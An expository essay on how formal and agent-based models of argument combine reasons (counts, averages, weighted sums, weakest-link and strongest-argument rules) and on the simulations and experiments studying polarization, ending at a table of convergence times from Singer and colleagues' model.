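# How formal models of argument combine reasons: sums, weakest links and degrees of belief

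## Reasons, arguments and the steps at which strengths are combined

A formal model of argument describes mathematically how the reasons for and against a claim bear on whether to accept it. Philosophers use such models to study good reasoning, computer scientists use them to build programs that draw conclusions from incomplete information, and social scientists use them to simulate debates. A model that assigns strengths to reasons also needs a rule for combining those strengths into a single opinion. Researchers have tried counting the reasons on each side, averaging them, adding up their weights, taking the strength of the weakest premise or the strongest argument, and updating probabilities. These rules can produce different opinions from the same reasons, and philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, is correct.

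### Simulated debates

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals ("agents") follow simple rules. In an agent-based model of argumentative opinion dynamics, each agent holds reasons about some question and passes reasons on to other agents. The program computes each agent's opinion from the reasons the agent currently holds. Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *Argumentative Agent-Based Models*, a survey of the field. The program first gives the agents some initial reasons. In each round, the agents communicate, store what they have heard (and perhaps forget something else), and update their opinions. The run stops when the group has settled into agreement or into stable camps, or after a fixed number of rounds. Researchers want to know, among other things, why some exchanges end in consensus and others in bi-polarization,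 the splitting of a group into two camps whose opinions move apart.

The survey gives an example about whether to make a workshop hybrid (partly online). Two arguments favour it: people will fly less, and some scholars have no travel budget. Two oppose it: discussion goes deeper in person, and videoconferencing causes delays. Woody and Zora can each remember only three arguments. Woody remembers both arguments in favour and the one about deeper discussion, while Zora remembers the one about travel budgets and both arguments against. Woody tells Zora the argument about flying less. Her memory is full, so she drops the argument she learned first, the one about videoconferencing, and ends up with the same three arguments as Woody.

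Given the same exchange of arguments, whether she changes her mind depends on the rule the program uses to combine them. If it counts arguments, she does, because two now favor the hybrid workshop and only one is against it. If it weighs them, she still opposes the workshop as long as the point about deeper discussion has enough weight.

No formal model of debate gets by without some decision of this sort, as Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, pointed out. Such models, in Betz's words, "inevitably rest on highly contested normative theories". Betz names five of the contested questions:

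- whether individual reasons accrue by addition, where to accrue means to combine into a joint strength;
- whether the weakest link alone fixes the strength of a collection of reasons;
- whether an argument that nobody defends is untenable for everyone;
- whether one can represent every argument as a deductive inference, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion;
- whether degrees of belief that behave like probabilities govern the reasoning that is not deductive.

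Betz responded by using a language model to do the judging. The first two items on the list, adding reasons up and going by the weakest one, are mostly compatible, but it takes a few definitions to see why.

### The basic terms

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against believing a claim or doing an act. A $25 toll is a reason not to cross a bridge, and a good film showing on the other side is a reason to cross it. Reasons vary in strength, or weight. *Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) takes its examples from the jury room of the film *12 Angry Men*. A shop owner reports having sold the unusual murder knife to the defendant, which is a strong reason to believe the defendant is guilty. The defendant also has the hair colour a witness reported, which is a weak reason to believe it.

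An argument has more structure than a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* defines it as a collection of propositions, some of which (the premises) serve as reasons for another (the conclusion). Modellers use the word more loosely. The "arguments" that Woody and Zora exchange each support a side but have no premises that the program can inspect, so "reasons" would be a better name for them.

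Premises can support a conclusion in two ways, and Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, illustrates both with a fire at a university. Suppose someone argues that there is a fire because smoke is coming from the building, and if smoke is coming from it then there is a fire. These premises are *linked* because they support the conclusion only together, so a critic who refutes either one defeats the whole argument. Suppose instead that Virgil and Vanessa each sincerely say there is a fire. These premises are *convergent* because each supports the conclusion separately. If Vanessa turns out to be unreliable, Virgil's statement still supports it.

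Reasons can also be opposed, again in two ways. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an overview of reasoning whose conclusions further information can overturn, gives the example of someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells this person that not all swans are white. His report is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. Next, a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent. The friend's remark is an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to doubt the connection between Herbert's saying something and its being true. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

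This difference matters when reasons are stored as plain numbers for and against, because a rebutter can be entered as one more reason on the other side but an undercutter cannot. Singer and colleagues concede that their model can only mimic both kinds of defeater, by giving the agent a countervailing reason. If the shop owner in the jury example turns out to be a liar, the model can represent this as a reason for innocence that cancels the knife evidence. But a juror who heard only this reason, and not the knife evidence, would move towards acquittal, even though learning that an unheard witness lies is no evidence of whether the defendant did it.

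The last term, *degree of belief* or credence, means a person's confidence in a claim, represented as a probability between 0 and 1. Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, describes someone who is very confident that it will snow tomorrow, which a number close to 1 can represent. The same person may have little confidence that it will rain, yet be very confident that it will rain *on the condition that* the meteorologist says so. The degree of belief in a claim is different from the strength of a reason for it, so strong evidence for something very improbable may still leave a person doubting it. On the accounts that explain strength by probability, a reason's strength depends on how far it shifts the degree of belief, not on the resulting degree of belief.

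### Within an argument, across arguments, between sides

Strengths combine at three steps, and a rule that suits one step may not suit the others. The first step combines the reliability of an argument's premises and inferences to determine how well the argument supports its conclusion. The second combines the strengths of the arguments on each side of a claim into an overall strength for that side. The third compares the overall strengths of the two sides to form an opinion on the claim.

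Walton's fire example shows the difference between combining strengths within an argument and combining them across arguments. Plausibility runs from 0 to 1. In the first argument, a passerby reported smoke (0.9), and if a passerby reported smoke, there is a fire (only 0.2, since passersby make mistakes). In the second, the fire chief reported a fire (0.6), and if the chief reported a fire, there is one (0.8). The premises within each argument are linked, and for linked premises Walton uses the weakest link principle, by which an argument is as strong as the weakest of its premises and inference steps. The passerby's argument therefore gets 0.2 and the chief's gets 0.6. Walton then takes the larger number, 0.6, but the weakest link principle does not require that choice. One could accept both numbers and still hold that the two reports together support the conclusion more than the better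 one does alone.

A single program can use a weakest-link rule for premises and a cumulative rule for separate arguments. Walton describes a 1986 expert system (a program that reproduces a specialist's advice) that does both. It takes the lowest confidence among the conditions that must all hold for a rule to apply, then multiplies it by the confidence in the rule itself. When two rules support the same conclusion, another formula combines their values into one larger than either. In an example about a volatile stock, 0.36 and 0.56 yield 0.72. The formula differs from plain addition, which could push the total above 1.

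The weakest link principle determines the strength of a single argument, while the additive rule determines the combined strength of several reasons by summing their individual strengths. A person can consistently accept both, but each gives the wrong result when applied to the other's subject. If the weakest link principle governed separate reasons, a prosecutor with the knife evidence would damage the case by also mentioning the hair colour. If addition governed linked premises, an argument would gain strength with every further premise it needed, even though each is one more thing that could be false. Betz's phrase "a collection of reasons" does not distinguish linked from separate reasons, which is why addition and the weakest link appear to be competing principles on that list.

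The main alternative to addition is the strongest-argument rule, under which several arguments for one conclusion support it only as much as the strongest of them does. Walton adopts this rule for convergent arguments. So does Pollock (2001) in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, which gives each of the three steps its own rule. Pollock takes the minimum strength within an argument and the maximum across arguments for the same conclusion. He applies the maximum only to reasons for belief, and grants that reasons for action seem to accumulate. Between opposing sides, he subtracts the opposing strength, and the result is zero if the opposition is at least as strong. Singer and colleagues also subtract one side from the other, but they add the strengths of arguments for the same conclusion.

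Philosophers of action and belief use a related distinction, which Nair credits to Selim Berker, between an *aggregation function* and a *comparison function*. An aggregation function takes the individual reasons with their strengths and returns how strongly they support each act or belief overall. A comparison function takes those results and returns a verdict on what one ought to do or believe. Suppose the toll bridge leads to a restaurant as well as the film, and only the two together are worth $25. The aggregation function gives the joint strength of film and restaurant, and the comparison function weighs it against the toll and returns the verdict that one ought to cross. Berker's distinction covers combining strengths across arguments and comparing sides, but not combining strengths within an argument, because the reasons enter the aggregation function with their strengths already fixed.

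Most simulated reasons come with a weight already attached. In Singer and colleagues' model, for example, whatever goes into a reason's weight is settled before the program starts. This keeps the model simple, but Singer and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents one agent from offering a conditional while another supplies the fact that triggers it. Real jurors commonly build linked arguments together in this way.

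Outside simulations, linked and convergent reasons are harder to tell apart than the university fire suggests. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, repeats a well-known puzzle case: his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down, therefore he has been swimming. One can reasonably read the two premises as separate signs or as a single joint one. If the wet suit has strength 2 and the hair strength 1, someone who treats them as linked and applies the weakest link principle gets 1, while someone who treats them as separate and adds gets 3.

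A common test for whether an argument is linked or convergent is to remove one premise and see how much support remains. Yu objects that this requires judging the premises before settling the argument's structure. Consider the argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. The two reasons are separate, but both are false, so removing either one leaves the conclusion with no support, and the test classes the argument as linked. Yu proposes instead counting how many standard patterns of argument the text fits. The conference paper *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) allows that there may be no fact of the matter about which kind a given argument is. If that is right, some arguments have no determinate strength even for a modeller who has chosen a rule for every step at which strengths are combined, because nothing settles which rule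 applies.

### Description or standard

Each of these rules can be read as a description of how people reason or as a standard of good judgement. Experiments can refute the psychological claim that people add up the weights of their reasons, but finding that hardly anyone does so would not refute the claim that they should. Evidence against one reading is often not evidence against the other. For example, addition counts overlapping reasons twice, which is an objection to it as a standard, but it may still be an accurate description, since people may well count things twice.

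Models of debate can be descriptive or normative. According to Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues, modellers who track how persuasive each argument is for an agent often appeal to Persuasive Argument Theory, a descriptive theory from psychology on which people form opinions according to the persuasiveness of the arguments for and against that they have met. Singer and colleagues need a normative claim, because they argue that rational agents with limited memories can polarize, and they assume that a belief is rational when the agent's reasons support it. If adding weights were a poor way to judge what one's reasons support, their agents would not be rational in this sense, even if they behaved like real people.

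Pollock's position is harder to classify. Pollock wants a theory of what a reasoner ought to believe, but tests it against how people judge particular cases: "It is human intuitions about correct reasoning that we want to capture." Spohn argues in *A Brief Comparison of Pollock’s Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions* that the theory is "normatively defective" because it gives a procedure for computing what to believe without independently justifying the basic inference rules. This criticism matters to anyone who wants to call simulated agents rational, though not to someone who wants only a description.

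Betz's remark about contested *normative* theories is for this reason a little too narrow. A modeller must either rely on such a theory or claim only to describe how people judge, which requires evidence that people do combine reasons that way.

### The five-reasons case

Singer and colleagues give a small example that any of the rules can take as input. An agent has five reasons that bear on a claim P:

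| Reason | Supports | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | P | 2.0 |
| B | P | 2.0 |
| C | P | 2.0 |
| D | P | 0.5 |
| E | not-P | 3.5 |

P might be the claim that the defendant is guilty. Four of the five reasons favour P, but the heaviest is against it, so counting the reasons and going by the heaviest one give opposite answers. The example leaves open what a weight of 2.0 measures, how anyone arrived at it, and how A, B and C are related. The table would look the same whether they were three witnesses who each saw the defendant near the scene or three newspapers repeating the word of a single witness.

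## Opinion as a count or average of pro and con arguments

The simplest rule for turning a list of reasons into an opinion ignores their weights. Each reason for the claim gets the value +1 and each reason against it gets −1, and the opinion is either the sum (the net count) or the mean of these values. In the five-reasons case, A, B, C and D contribute +1 each and E contributes −1, so the net count is +3 and the mean is 0.6. The mean ranges from −1, when every reason is against the claim, to +1, when every reason is for it, so 0.6 is a fairly firm opinion that P is true. Reason D, with a weight of 0.5, counts as much as E, with a weight of 3.5.

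Sociologists count or average pro and con arguments to study how exchanging arguments affects a group. Treating all arguments alike keeps the model simple, though hardly anyone would defend this rule as a way to reach a verdict in a murder trial. Later work of this kind starts from the model in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* (Mäs and Flache, 2013). The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) still gives the same rule, in which an agent's opinion is the average of its arguments, each scored +1 for pro or −1 for con.

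### The theory behind the model

In older models of opinion dynamics, agents exchange opinions, not arguments. Each agent moves part of the way towards the opinions of the agents it talks to, and the group eventually agrees unless part of it has no contact with the rest. Modellers who wanted to produce opposing camps usually added negative influence, the assumption that people shift their opinions away from those of people they dislike or disagree with. Mäs and Flache found the evidence for this assumption weak. Many experiments detected no such effect, and in some that did, participants who moved away from an out-group may have been following more extreme members of their own group.

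Persuasive Argument Theory offered an alternative to negative influence. Psychologists developed it to explain group polarization, in which a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterwards. (Bi-polarization, by contrast, means that a group splits in two.) An essay published by Fathom gives the example of a group that leans against gun control. Its members can produce many arguments against gun control and only a few weak ones for it, so the discussion gives each of them more reasons to oppose it. A model in which people average their opinions cannot reproduce this, because averaging leaves the opinions of two people who already agree unchanged.

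On this theory, an argument changes someone's opinion only if it is new to that person. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied how groups pool what their members know, and similarly distinguished shared information, which everyone has before the discussion, from unshared information, which only one member has.

The main rival explanation was social comparison, which holds that people shift because they compare their positions with those of others. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintains that arguments alone are enough, though the paper defends its authors' own theory against critics. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports a more telling test, in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. Each discussion group combined two subgroups of similar size that favoured opposite sides. Social comparison implied that the gap between the subgroups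 would grow, while Persuasive Argument Theory implied that it would shrink, presumably because each side would hear arguments it lacked. The gap shrank greatly, although the groups also showed a much smaller shift of the usual polarizing kind.

On its own, the theory has trouble explaining opposing camps, because it predicts that mixed groups will converge when they talk. Mäs and Flache therefore added homophily, the tendency to interact with people similar to oneself. When supporters talk mostly to supporters and opponents to opponents, group polarization makes each side more extreme, and the two sides move apart without anyone trying to distance themselves from the other.

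### One round of the model

The model contains a fixed stock of pro arguments (+1) and con arguments (−1). Each agent holds a fixed number *S* of them, which stands for the limits of human memory, and the agent's opinion is their mean:

opinion = (number of pro arguments held − number of con arguments held) / *S*

An agent with six pro arguments and no con arguments has an opinion of 1, while an agent with three of each has an opinion of 0.

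1. The program picks one agent at random to be the listener.
2. It picks a speaker from the other agents, favouring those whose opinions are close to the listener's.
3. It picks one of the speaker's arguments at random, and the listener adopts it as the most recent.
4. If the argument is new to the listener, the listener forgets the least recent of the old ones. If the listener already held it, the argument just moves to the top of the ranking and the opinion stays as it was.

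The ranking determines how long an argument survives in memory. It has no effect on how much the argument counts.

Suppose an agent holds ten arguments, six pro and four con, and so has an opinion of 0.2. A new pro argument raises the opinion to 0.4 if it replaces a con argument and leaves it unchanged if it replaces another pro argument. One conversation can therefore change this agent's opinion by at most 0.2.

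The choice of speaker depends on *h*, the strength of homophily. Two agents' similarity is 1 minus half the distance between their opinions, which gives 1 for identical opinions and 0 for opposite extremes. Each candidate's chance of becoming the speaker is proportional to this similarity raised to the power *h*. At *h* = 0, every candidate whose opinion is not at the opposite extreme has the same chance. At *h* = 9, a listener at +1 is about 500 times as likely to choose a given agent at +1 as a given agent at 0. Mäs and Flache describe contact between agents with different opinions at this setting as extremely unlikely. This slightly overstates the effect, because with ten arguments per agent, a candidate one step away (0.2) is still 39 per cent as likely to be chosen as one with the same opinion.

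A run can end in only two ways. Either all agents hold the same arguments, or they form two camps with opinions of −1 and +1. Each camp has its own set of arguments, and the two can no longer interact because their similarity is zero.

### Simulated groups that split

For their first demonstration, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 agents ten arguments from a stock of 30 pro and 30 con, and set *h* to 9. Every agent began with five arguments on each side, so every opinion was exactly 0. Agents who average opinions would have stayed at 0, but these agents held the same opinion for different reasons, so they could still give each other new arguments. An agent who learned a pro argument and forgot a con argument moved to 0.2, became more likely to talk to others on the pro side, and picked up more pro arguments from them. After about 10,000 conversations, opinions had spread almost evenly across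 the scale. After 15,000 there were two peaks, and after 30,000 (about 300 updates per agent) nearly the whole population was at one extreme or the other, in groups of roughly equal size.

Mäs and Flache chose those settings to favour a split. In a second set of simulations, they varied *h* from 0 to 8 in steps of one, with 500 runs at each value. This time they used 20 agents, each holding six arguments from a stock of 20 pro and 20 con, and spread the starting opinions evenly over the scale. Every run with *h* below 3 ended in consensus. At *h* = 3, one of the 500 runs ended in a split, and the share of splits rose as *h* increased further.

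So the group splits only when homophily is very strong. At *h* = 3, a listener at +1 is eight times as likely to choose a given agent at +1 as a given neutral agent, yet the group almost never splits. Listeners occasionally learn a counterargument from a dissimilar agent and pass it on to like-minded agents, which moves the whole camp back towards the middle. Groups whose agents have larger memories split less often, because the agents retain a counterargument for longer. Mäs and Flache doubt whether homophily in the United States is strong enough to account for the growing divisions that scholars have reported over abortion or the Iraq war.

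### A leisure centre between two towns

Mäs and Flache also tested the mechanism on people. They asked groups of eight students at the University of Groningen to imagine discussing whether to build a leisure centre in town A, in town B or somewhere in between. Each student received three of twelve arguments. One argument, for example, was that town A has a university, so a centre near it would attract more students. Half of each group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received the reverse. The students then marked their preferred location on a scale from −50 (town A) to +50 (town B).

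Each student then had seven exchanges by computer, one with every other member of the group. The first three partners had the same balance of arguments as the student, and the last four had the opposite balance. In one condition the partners saw only each other's opinions, in another each sent the other one argument, and in a third they did both. The students did not know how the experimenters had arranged the order.

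In the model, agents become extreme partly because they forget counterarguments. Students are unlikely to forget much in a short session, and one who heard and remembered all twelve arguments would end up in the middle. Mäs and Flache showed students a running list of every argument they had encountered and gave everyone on the same side the same counterargument. So during the first three exchanges, students could hear new arguments for the side they already favoured but no new ones against it.

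The results for 96 students matched the model's predictions. In the first phase, an index of how far the group had split rose by 1.71 per exchange when students sent only arguments and by 1.91 when they sent both arguments and opinions. It did not change significantly when they saw only opinions. Once students met partners from the other side, the index fell in all three conditions, by 2.75 per exchange with arguments only, 2.74 with both, and 1.01 with opinions only. This is evidence against negative influence, at least among strangers who know nothing about each other's group memberships.

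The experiment supports the claim that like-minded people can push each other toward more extreme opinions by trading arguments, but it is much weaker support for giving every argument the same value. Mäs and Flache ran 18 sessions and excluded six, because in each of those six more than one student started out favouring the town for which he or she had fewer arguments. Excluding these sessions made sense, since the first three exchanges were supposed to pair like-minded students. But the students who favoured the town with fewer arguments evidently found one argument more important than the other two combined, even though Mäs and Flache had picked the twelve arguments from a larger set because people in pilot studies rated them all as important.

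### What equal values leave out

Mäs and Flache state that they assume all arguments have equal weight "for simplicity", and other modellers instead give each argument a weight and add up the weights. Two other assumptions would remain even with weights. The first is that arguments do not interact. The rule counts each of two linked premises as a separate argument, even when an agent holds only one of them.

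The model also doesn't allow one argument to attack another. An undercutter can only be added as one more argument for the other side, as in Singer and colleagues' model. Later versions replace the list of arguments with a network in which some arguments attack others.

A count also depends on what one treats as a single argument. If reasons A, B and C in the five-reasons case are three newspapers repeating one witness, entering them as one argument lowers the net count from +3 to +1 and the mean from 0.6 to 0.33. An opponent could instead split E into four smaller points and produce a tie. The rule doesn't specify which list is right. In simulations the modeller fixes the list in advance, but anyone applying the rule to a real debate would first have to decide how to divide the arguments.

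In Mäs and Flache's model, an agent who hears a familiar argument again keeps the same opinion. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of discussion groups talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeated expression made the members' attitudes more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A count of distinct arguments leaves out this effect, which makes it less accurate as a description of people. Ignoring repetition is still arguably the right standard for reasoning, since hearing the same argument again usually gives no new reason to believe its conclusion.

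### Adding or averaging

When every agent holds the same number of arguments, *S*, it makes no difference whether the program adds or averages them. The mean is the sum divided by *S*, so both rules rank the agents in the same order.

When agents know different numbers of arguments, averaging and summing can produce different rankings of how extreme their opinions are. If one agent knows a single pro argument and another knows nine pro arguments and one con argument, the first is more extreme by the mean (1 versus 0.8) and the second by the sum (8 versus 1). Both rules always put an agent on the same side, because dividing the sum by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The difference in strength matters in a model with homophily, where the strength of an agent's opinion affects whom the agent talks to.

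The sum and the mean differ more when arguments vary in strength. If a weak argument of strength 1 is added to a strong one of strength 3 for the same conclusion, the sum rises from 3 to 4, while the mean falls from 3 to 2. A speaker should therefore mention every point that helps at all if listeners add, but only the best one if they average.

The leisure centre experiment cannot show whether people sum or average arguments, because both rules predict a more extreme opinion. For a student who began with two arguments on one side and one on the other, and then heard three new ones for the favoured side, the mean rose from 0.33 to 0.67 and the sum from 1 to 4.

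The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who developed information integration theory, an account of how people combine several pieces of information into one judgement. In experiments published in 1965, Anderson asked people how much they would like someone described by a list of adjectives. Adding two moderately favourable adjectives to two highly favourable ones slightly lowered the impression, as averaging predicts, whereas summing predicts an improvement. But four highly favourable adjectives made a better impression than two, which a plain mean cannot explain, because the mean of equal values is the same however many there are.

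Anderson's solution was to include the person's initial impression in the average. Each piece of information *i* has a value *s*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ, and the initial impression has a value *s*₀ and a weight *w*₀:

response = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

The formula accounts for both of Anderson's findings. If the initial impression is neutral (0) and all weights equal 1, one argument of strength 3 gives a response of 1.5 and two give 2, so adding an equally strong argument helps. But adding an argument of strength 1 to a single argument of strength 3 gives about 1.33, which is less than the 1.5 from the strong argument alone.

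Irrelevant information has a similar effect to weak information. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981, after finding that people make less extreme predictions about someone when irrelevant details accompany informative ones. An irrelevant detail with the value 0 leaves a sum unchanged but pulls a mean towards 0. The dilution effect is therefore some evidence that people average. It is also a reason to think that they shouldn't, because an irrelevant fact ought not to change the answer. Mäs and Flache's rule cannot represent the effect, since every argument in their model has the value +1 or −1.

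Studies of persuasion have found that the number of arguments matters more than a plain mean allows. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number and persuasiveness of the arguments people received, and both made a difference. They concluded that a weighted-average version of Persuasive Argument Theory was incomplete because it did not account for the number of arguments. An average that includes an initial opinion, such as Anderson's, does account for it, so their result is stronger evidence against the plain mean than against averaging in general. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, also summarizes past research as showing that many arguments generally persuade better than few, provided they are compelling. That condition makes the summary compatible with Anderson's finding, which was about adding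 weaker material to a strong case.

On this evidence, an average that starts from a prior opinion describes people better than a plain sum or a plain mean, neither of which does so well. But Anderson's participants were forming impressions of imaginary people, and people may combine arguments differently in a debate with arguments on both sides.

### Arguments about power stations

Mäs and Flache's agents adopt any argument they hear, whatever they already think. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, replaced this assumption with one they could estimate from data. Their agents know of four pro and four con arguments and either believe or reject each. An agent's opinion is the number of pro arguments it believes minus the number of con arguments it believes, so it runs from −4 to +4. Because this is a sum, an agent that believes only one pro argument gets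 +1, whereas a mean would give it the maximum. Banisch and Shamon chose this set-up to match their survey's nine-point scale, not because of any evidence that people add up arguments.

The probability that an agent with opinion *o* accepts a pro argument is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βo*))

and for a con argument the sign of *o* is reversed. The parameter *β* measures biased processing, the tendency to accept arguments that fit one's present opinion and reject those that don't. At *β* = 0, agents accept every argument with probability ½. At *β* = 0.5, an agent at +4 accepts a pro argument with probability 0.88 and a con argument with probability 0.12.

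What happens when such an agent hears all eight arguments at once? It can gain only arguments it does not yet believe, and an agent on the pro side has fewer pro arguments left to gain than con arguments. That pulls it towards the middle, while the bias pushes it outwards. Averaged over all the combinations of arguments that could lie behind an opinion *o*, the expected change is

2 tanh(*βo*/2) − *o*/2

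The function tanh(*x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small and levels off at 1 when *x* is large, so the expected change near the middle of the scale is about (*β* − ½)*o*. The two forces balance there at *β* = ½. Hearing both sides makes people more moderate when *β* is below this value and more extreme when it is above. An agent at +2 moves by −1 on average if *β* = 0, by −0.08 if *β* = 0.5 and by +0.33 if *β* = 0.8. Banisch and Shamon suggest that this threshold may explain why experiments have produced conflicting results for decades on whether balanced information moderates or polarizes people.

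The data came from an online experiment that Shamon and other colleagues ran in Germany in 2017 with 1,078 people. Each participant read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity (coal, gas, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar or biomass), rated how persuasive each argument was, and stated their attitude to the technology before and after. People rated arguments for their own side as more persuasive, and the difference was largest among those with extreme attitudes. The value of *β* that best fitted the changes in attitude was about 0.5 overall, about 0.3 for gas and biomass, and about 0.6 for coal, wind and solar. The unbiased version (*β* = 0) fitted worse for all six technologies.

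The ratings are good evidence of bias, but the estimates of *β* are harder to interpret. If every participant had ignored the fourteen arguments and given the same answer twice, the formula could reproduce the lack of change only if the outward push cancelled the inward pull. With initial attitudes spread evenly over the scale, the best-fitting *β* would then be about 0.65, which is close to the estimate for coal, wind and solar. It is therefore hard to tell from attitude changes alone whether people weighed the arguments with a bias or were unaffected by them. Banisch and Shamon say that they have found the best value within one family of models, and that a different family might fit better.

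Other evidence suggests caution about strong bias. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments in which people who received political information shifted their views slightly in its direction. This is consistent with Banisch and Shamon's model, in which a pro argument can fail to persuade an opponent but never makes the opponent more hostile. If the effects are also about the same for different people, as the title suggests, that would be harder to reconcile with a large *β*.

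Even a small bias changes how the simulated groups behave. Banisch and Shamon let 100 agents exchange arguments with partners chosen at random, so without homophily. With *β* = 0, the group took about 5,000 steps on average to reach agreement, usually on a moderate opinion. At the tested values of *β* from 0.25 to 0.4, the whole group reached one extreme in fewer than 500 steps. From *β* = 0.5, some groups split into two camps for a while, and above 0.8 all of them did, for hundreds or thousands of steps, until one side won by chance. When Banisch and Shamon added a weak form of homophily that only stopped agents at −4 and +4 from talking to each other, splits appeared at lower values of *β* and could become permanent.

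So a group whose members accept arguments selectively can split without the very strong homophily that Mäs and Flache's model needs. Models with unbiased agents produce a moderate consensus when homophily is weak, but this may happen only because they leave out bias.

In a follow-up, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) tested whether the model also reproduces the distribution of attitudes in the survey. They added an outside source that supplies random pro and con arguments, like an even-handed news channel, and varied both its influence and *β*. For each technology, they found a combination that made the simulated distribution match the survey almost perfectly. The matching values of *β* were again moderate, and again lowest for gas and biomass, though the other technologies ranked differently than in the earlier estimates. With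 two adjustable parameters and a single distribution to match, a good fit is not very surprising. Banisch and Shamon acknowledge that other models might do equally well, and that they have no data on how these attitudes change over weeks or months. In the simulations, a steady supply of balanced information could, counterintuitively, make a split more likely at a given level of bias, because agents on each side kept finding new arguments to accept.

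### Groups whose members want different things

In all of these models, a pro argument counts as pro for everybody. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, dropped this assumption to study groups with conflicting interests, such as a hiring committee whose members look for different qualities. Six agents, in two subgroups of three, choose between options A, B and C. There are 30 arguments for each option, and an agent's preference for an option is the sum of the weights of the arguments they know for it. The same argument can have different weights for different agents. In one of their illustrations, an argument for A has a weight of 0.38 for a member of one subgroup and 0.28 for a member of the other, so learning it raises the second agent's preference for A from 0.57 to 0.85.

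An agent who knew all 90 arguments would give C a total of 1. Members of the first subgroup would give A a total of 1 + *d* and B a total of 1 − *d*, and members of the second subgroup would do the reverse, where *d* measures how far the two subgroups' interests diverge. The group can therefore agree only while some members are still mistaken about what is best for them. Stein and colleagues call such agreement ill-informed consensus.

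They compared two styles of arguing. Advocates tend to argue for whatever they currently like best. Diplomats do the same, except that they never argue for the option their listener likes least. When interests diverged strongly (*d* = 0.6), groups of diplomats reached consensus in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs, against 8 per cent for advocates. Advocates agreed more often when interests diverged only a little (*d* = 0.2), with 95 per cent of their groups reaching consensus, against 16 per cent for diplomats.

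Stein and colleagues trace the reversal to what agents believe at the start. Each agent begins with a random share of the arguments, so if interests are similar, first impressions depend largely on luck. Advocates then build on the initial majority until everyone has joined it, while diplomats get stuck because almost every option is somebody's least favourite and they will not press it on that person. If interests diverge strongly, most agents already know roughly what they want. Advocates then deepen the disagreement, while diplomats settle on C, which is nobody's favourite but is acceptable to both sides.

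The agreement on C depends on agents adding up the weights of the arguments they know. Because no argument in this model counts against an option, each new argument for C raises its total, and an option that comes up often enough can overtake one that an agent would prefer with full information. If agents instead averaged the weights of the arguments they knew for each option, further arguments of ordinary strength would not make C look any better, so discussing C more would no longer be enough to win the group over.

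## Opinion as a weighted sum of remembered reasons

Singer and colleagues compute an agent's opinion by adding the weights of the reasons it remembers for the claim and subtracting the weights of those it remembers against it. In the five-reasons case, A, B, C and D have a total weight of 6.5 for P and E has a weight of 3.5 against, so the agent believes P with strength 6.5 − 3.5 = 3.0. This matches the net count of +3 only by coincidence. If E had a weight of 7.0, the count would still be +3, but the weighted sum would be −0.5 and the agent would believe not-P.

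The agents in Singer and colleagues' model differ only in which reasons they remember. Everyone hears every reason that anyone shares, and a given reason has the same weight for all of them. The model therefore lacks both mechanisms that split groups in the models of Mäs and Flache and of Banisch and Shamon, which are choosing whom to listen to and processing reasons with a bias. Singer and colleagues note that giving reasons the same weight for everyone makes polarization harder to produce, since people who weigh the same reasons differently could easily disagree.

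### Three ways to forget

An agent with room for seven reasons first takes in an eighth and then has to drop one of the eight. Singer and colleagues compare three ways of choosing:

- *Simple-minded* agents forget a reason at random.
- *Weight-minded* agents forget the weakest reason, whichever side it supports.
- *Coherence-minded* agents work out which side all eight reasons favour and forget the weakest reason on the other side. If there is none, they forget the weakest reason on their own side.

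Suppose an agent that can remember only four reasons has just learned the last reason in the five-reasons case. If it is weight-minded, it forgets D and believes P with strength 2.5. If it is coherence-minded, it forgets E, even though E is the heaviest reason, because E is the only one against P. Its belief in P then rises from 3.0 to 6.5.

Singer gives an everyday example in Penn Today's *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen to each other*. Your friend Bob says that the United States produces a lot of corn, citing strong sales of a brand of truck often used to haul it. If you still think he is wrong, you now have a fact that weakly supports a claim you believe is false, and Singer calls that fact a good candidate for forgetting.

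### Fifty agents and five hundred reasons

In the main simulations, 50 agents each remember seven of 500 reasons. The program assigns each reason to P or not-P at random and draws its weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most reasons are weak and a few are strong. In each step of "pure deliberation", a random agent shares a random reason with the whole group. In "deliberation with outside input", every agent also receives a random reason from the world before anyone speaks.

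The table shows how many steps it took on average until all agents held the same reasons.

| Agents | Pure deliberation | With outside input |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 61,291 | 372 |
| Simple-minded | 3,633 | never |
| Weight-minded | 794 | 140 |
| Coherence-minded | only 36 of 1,000 runs converged | none of 1,000 runs converged |

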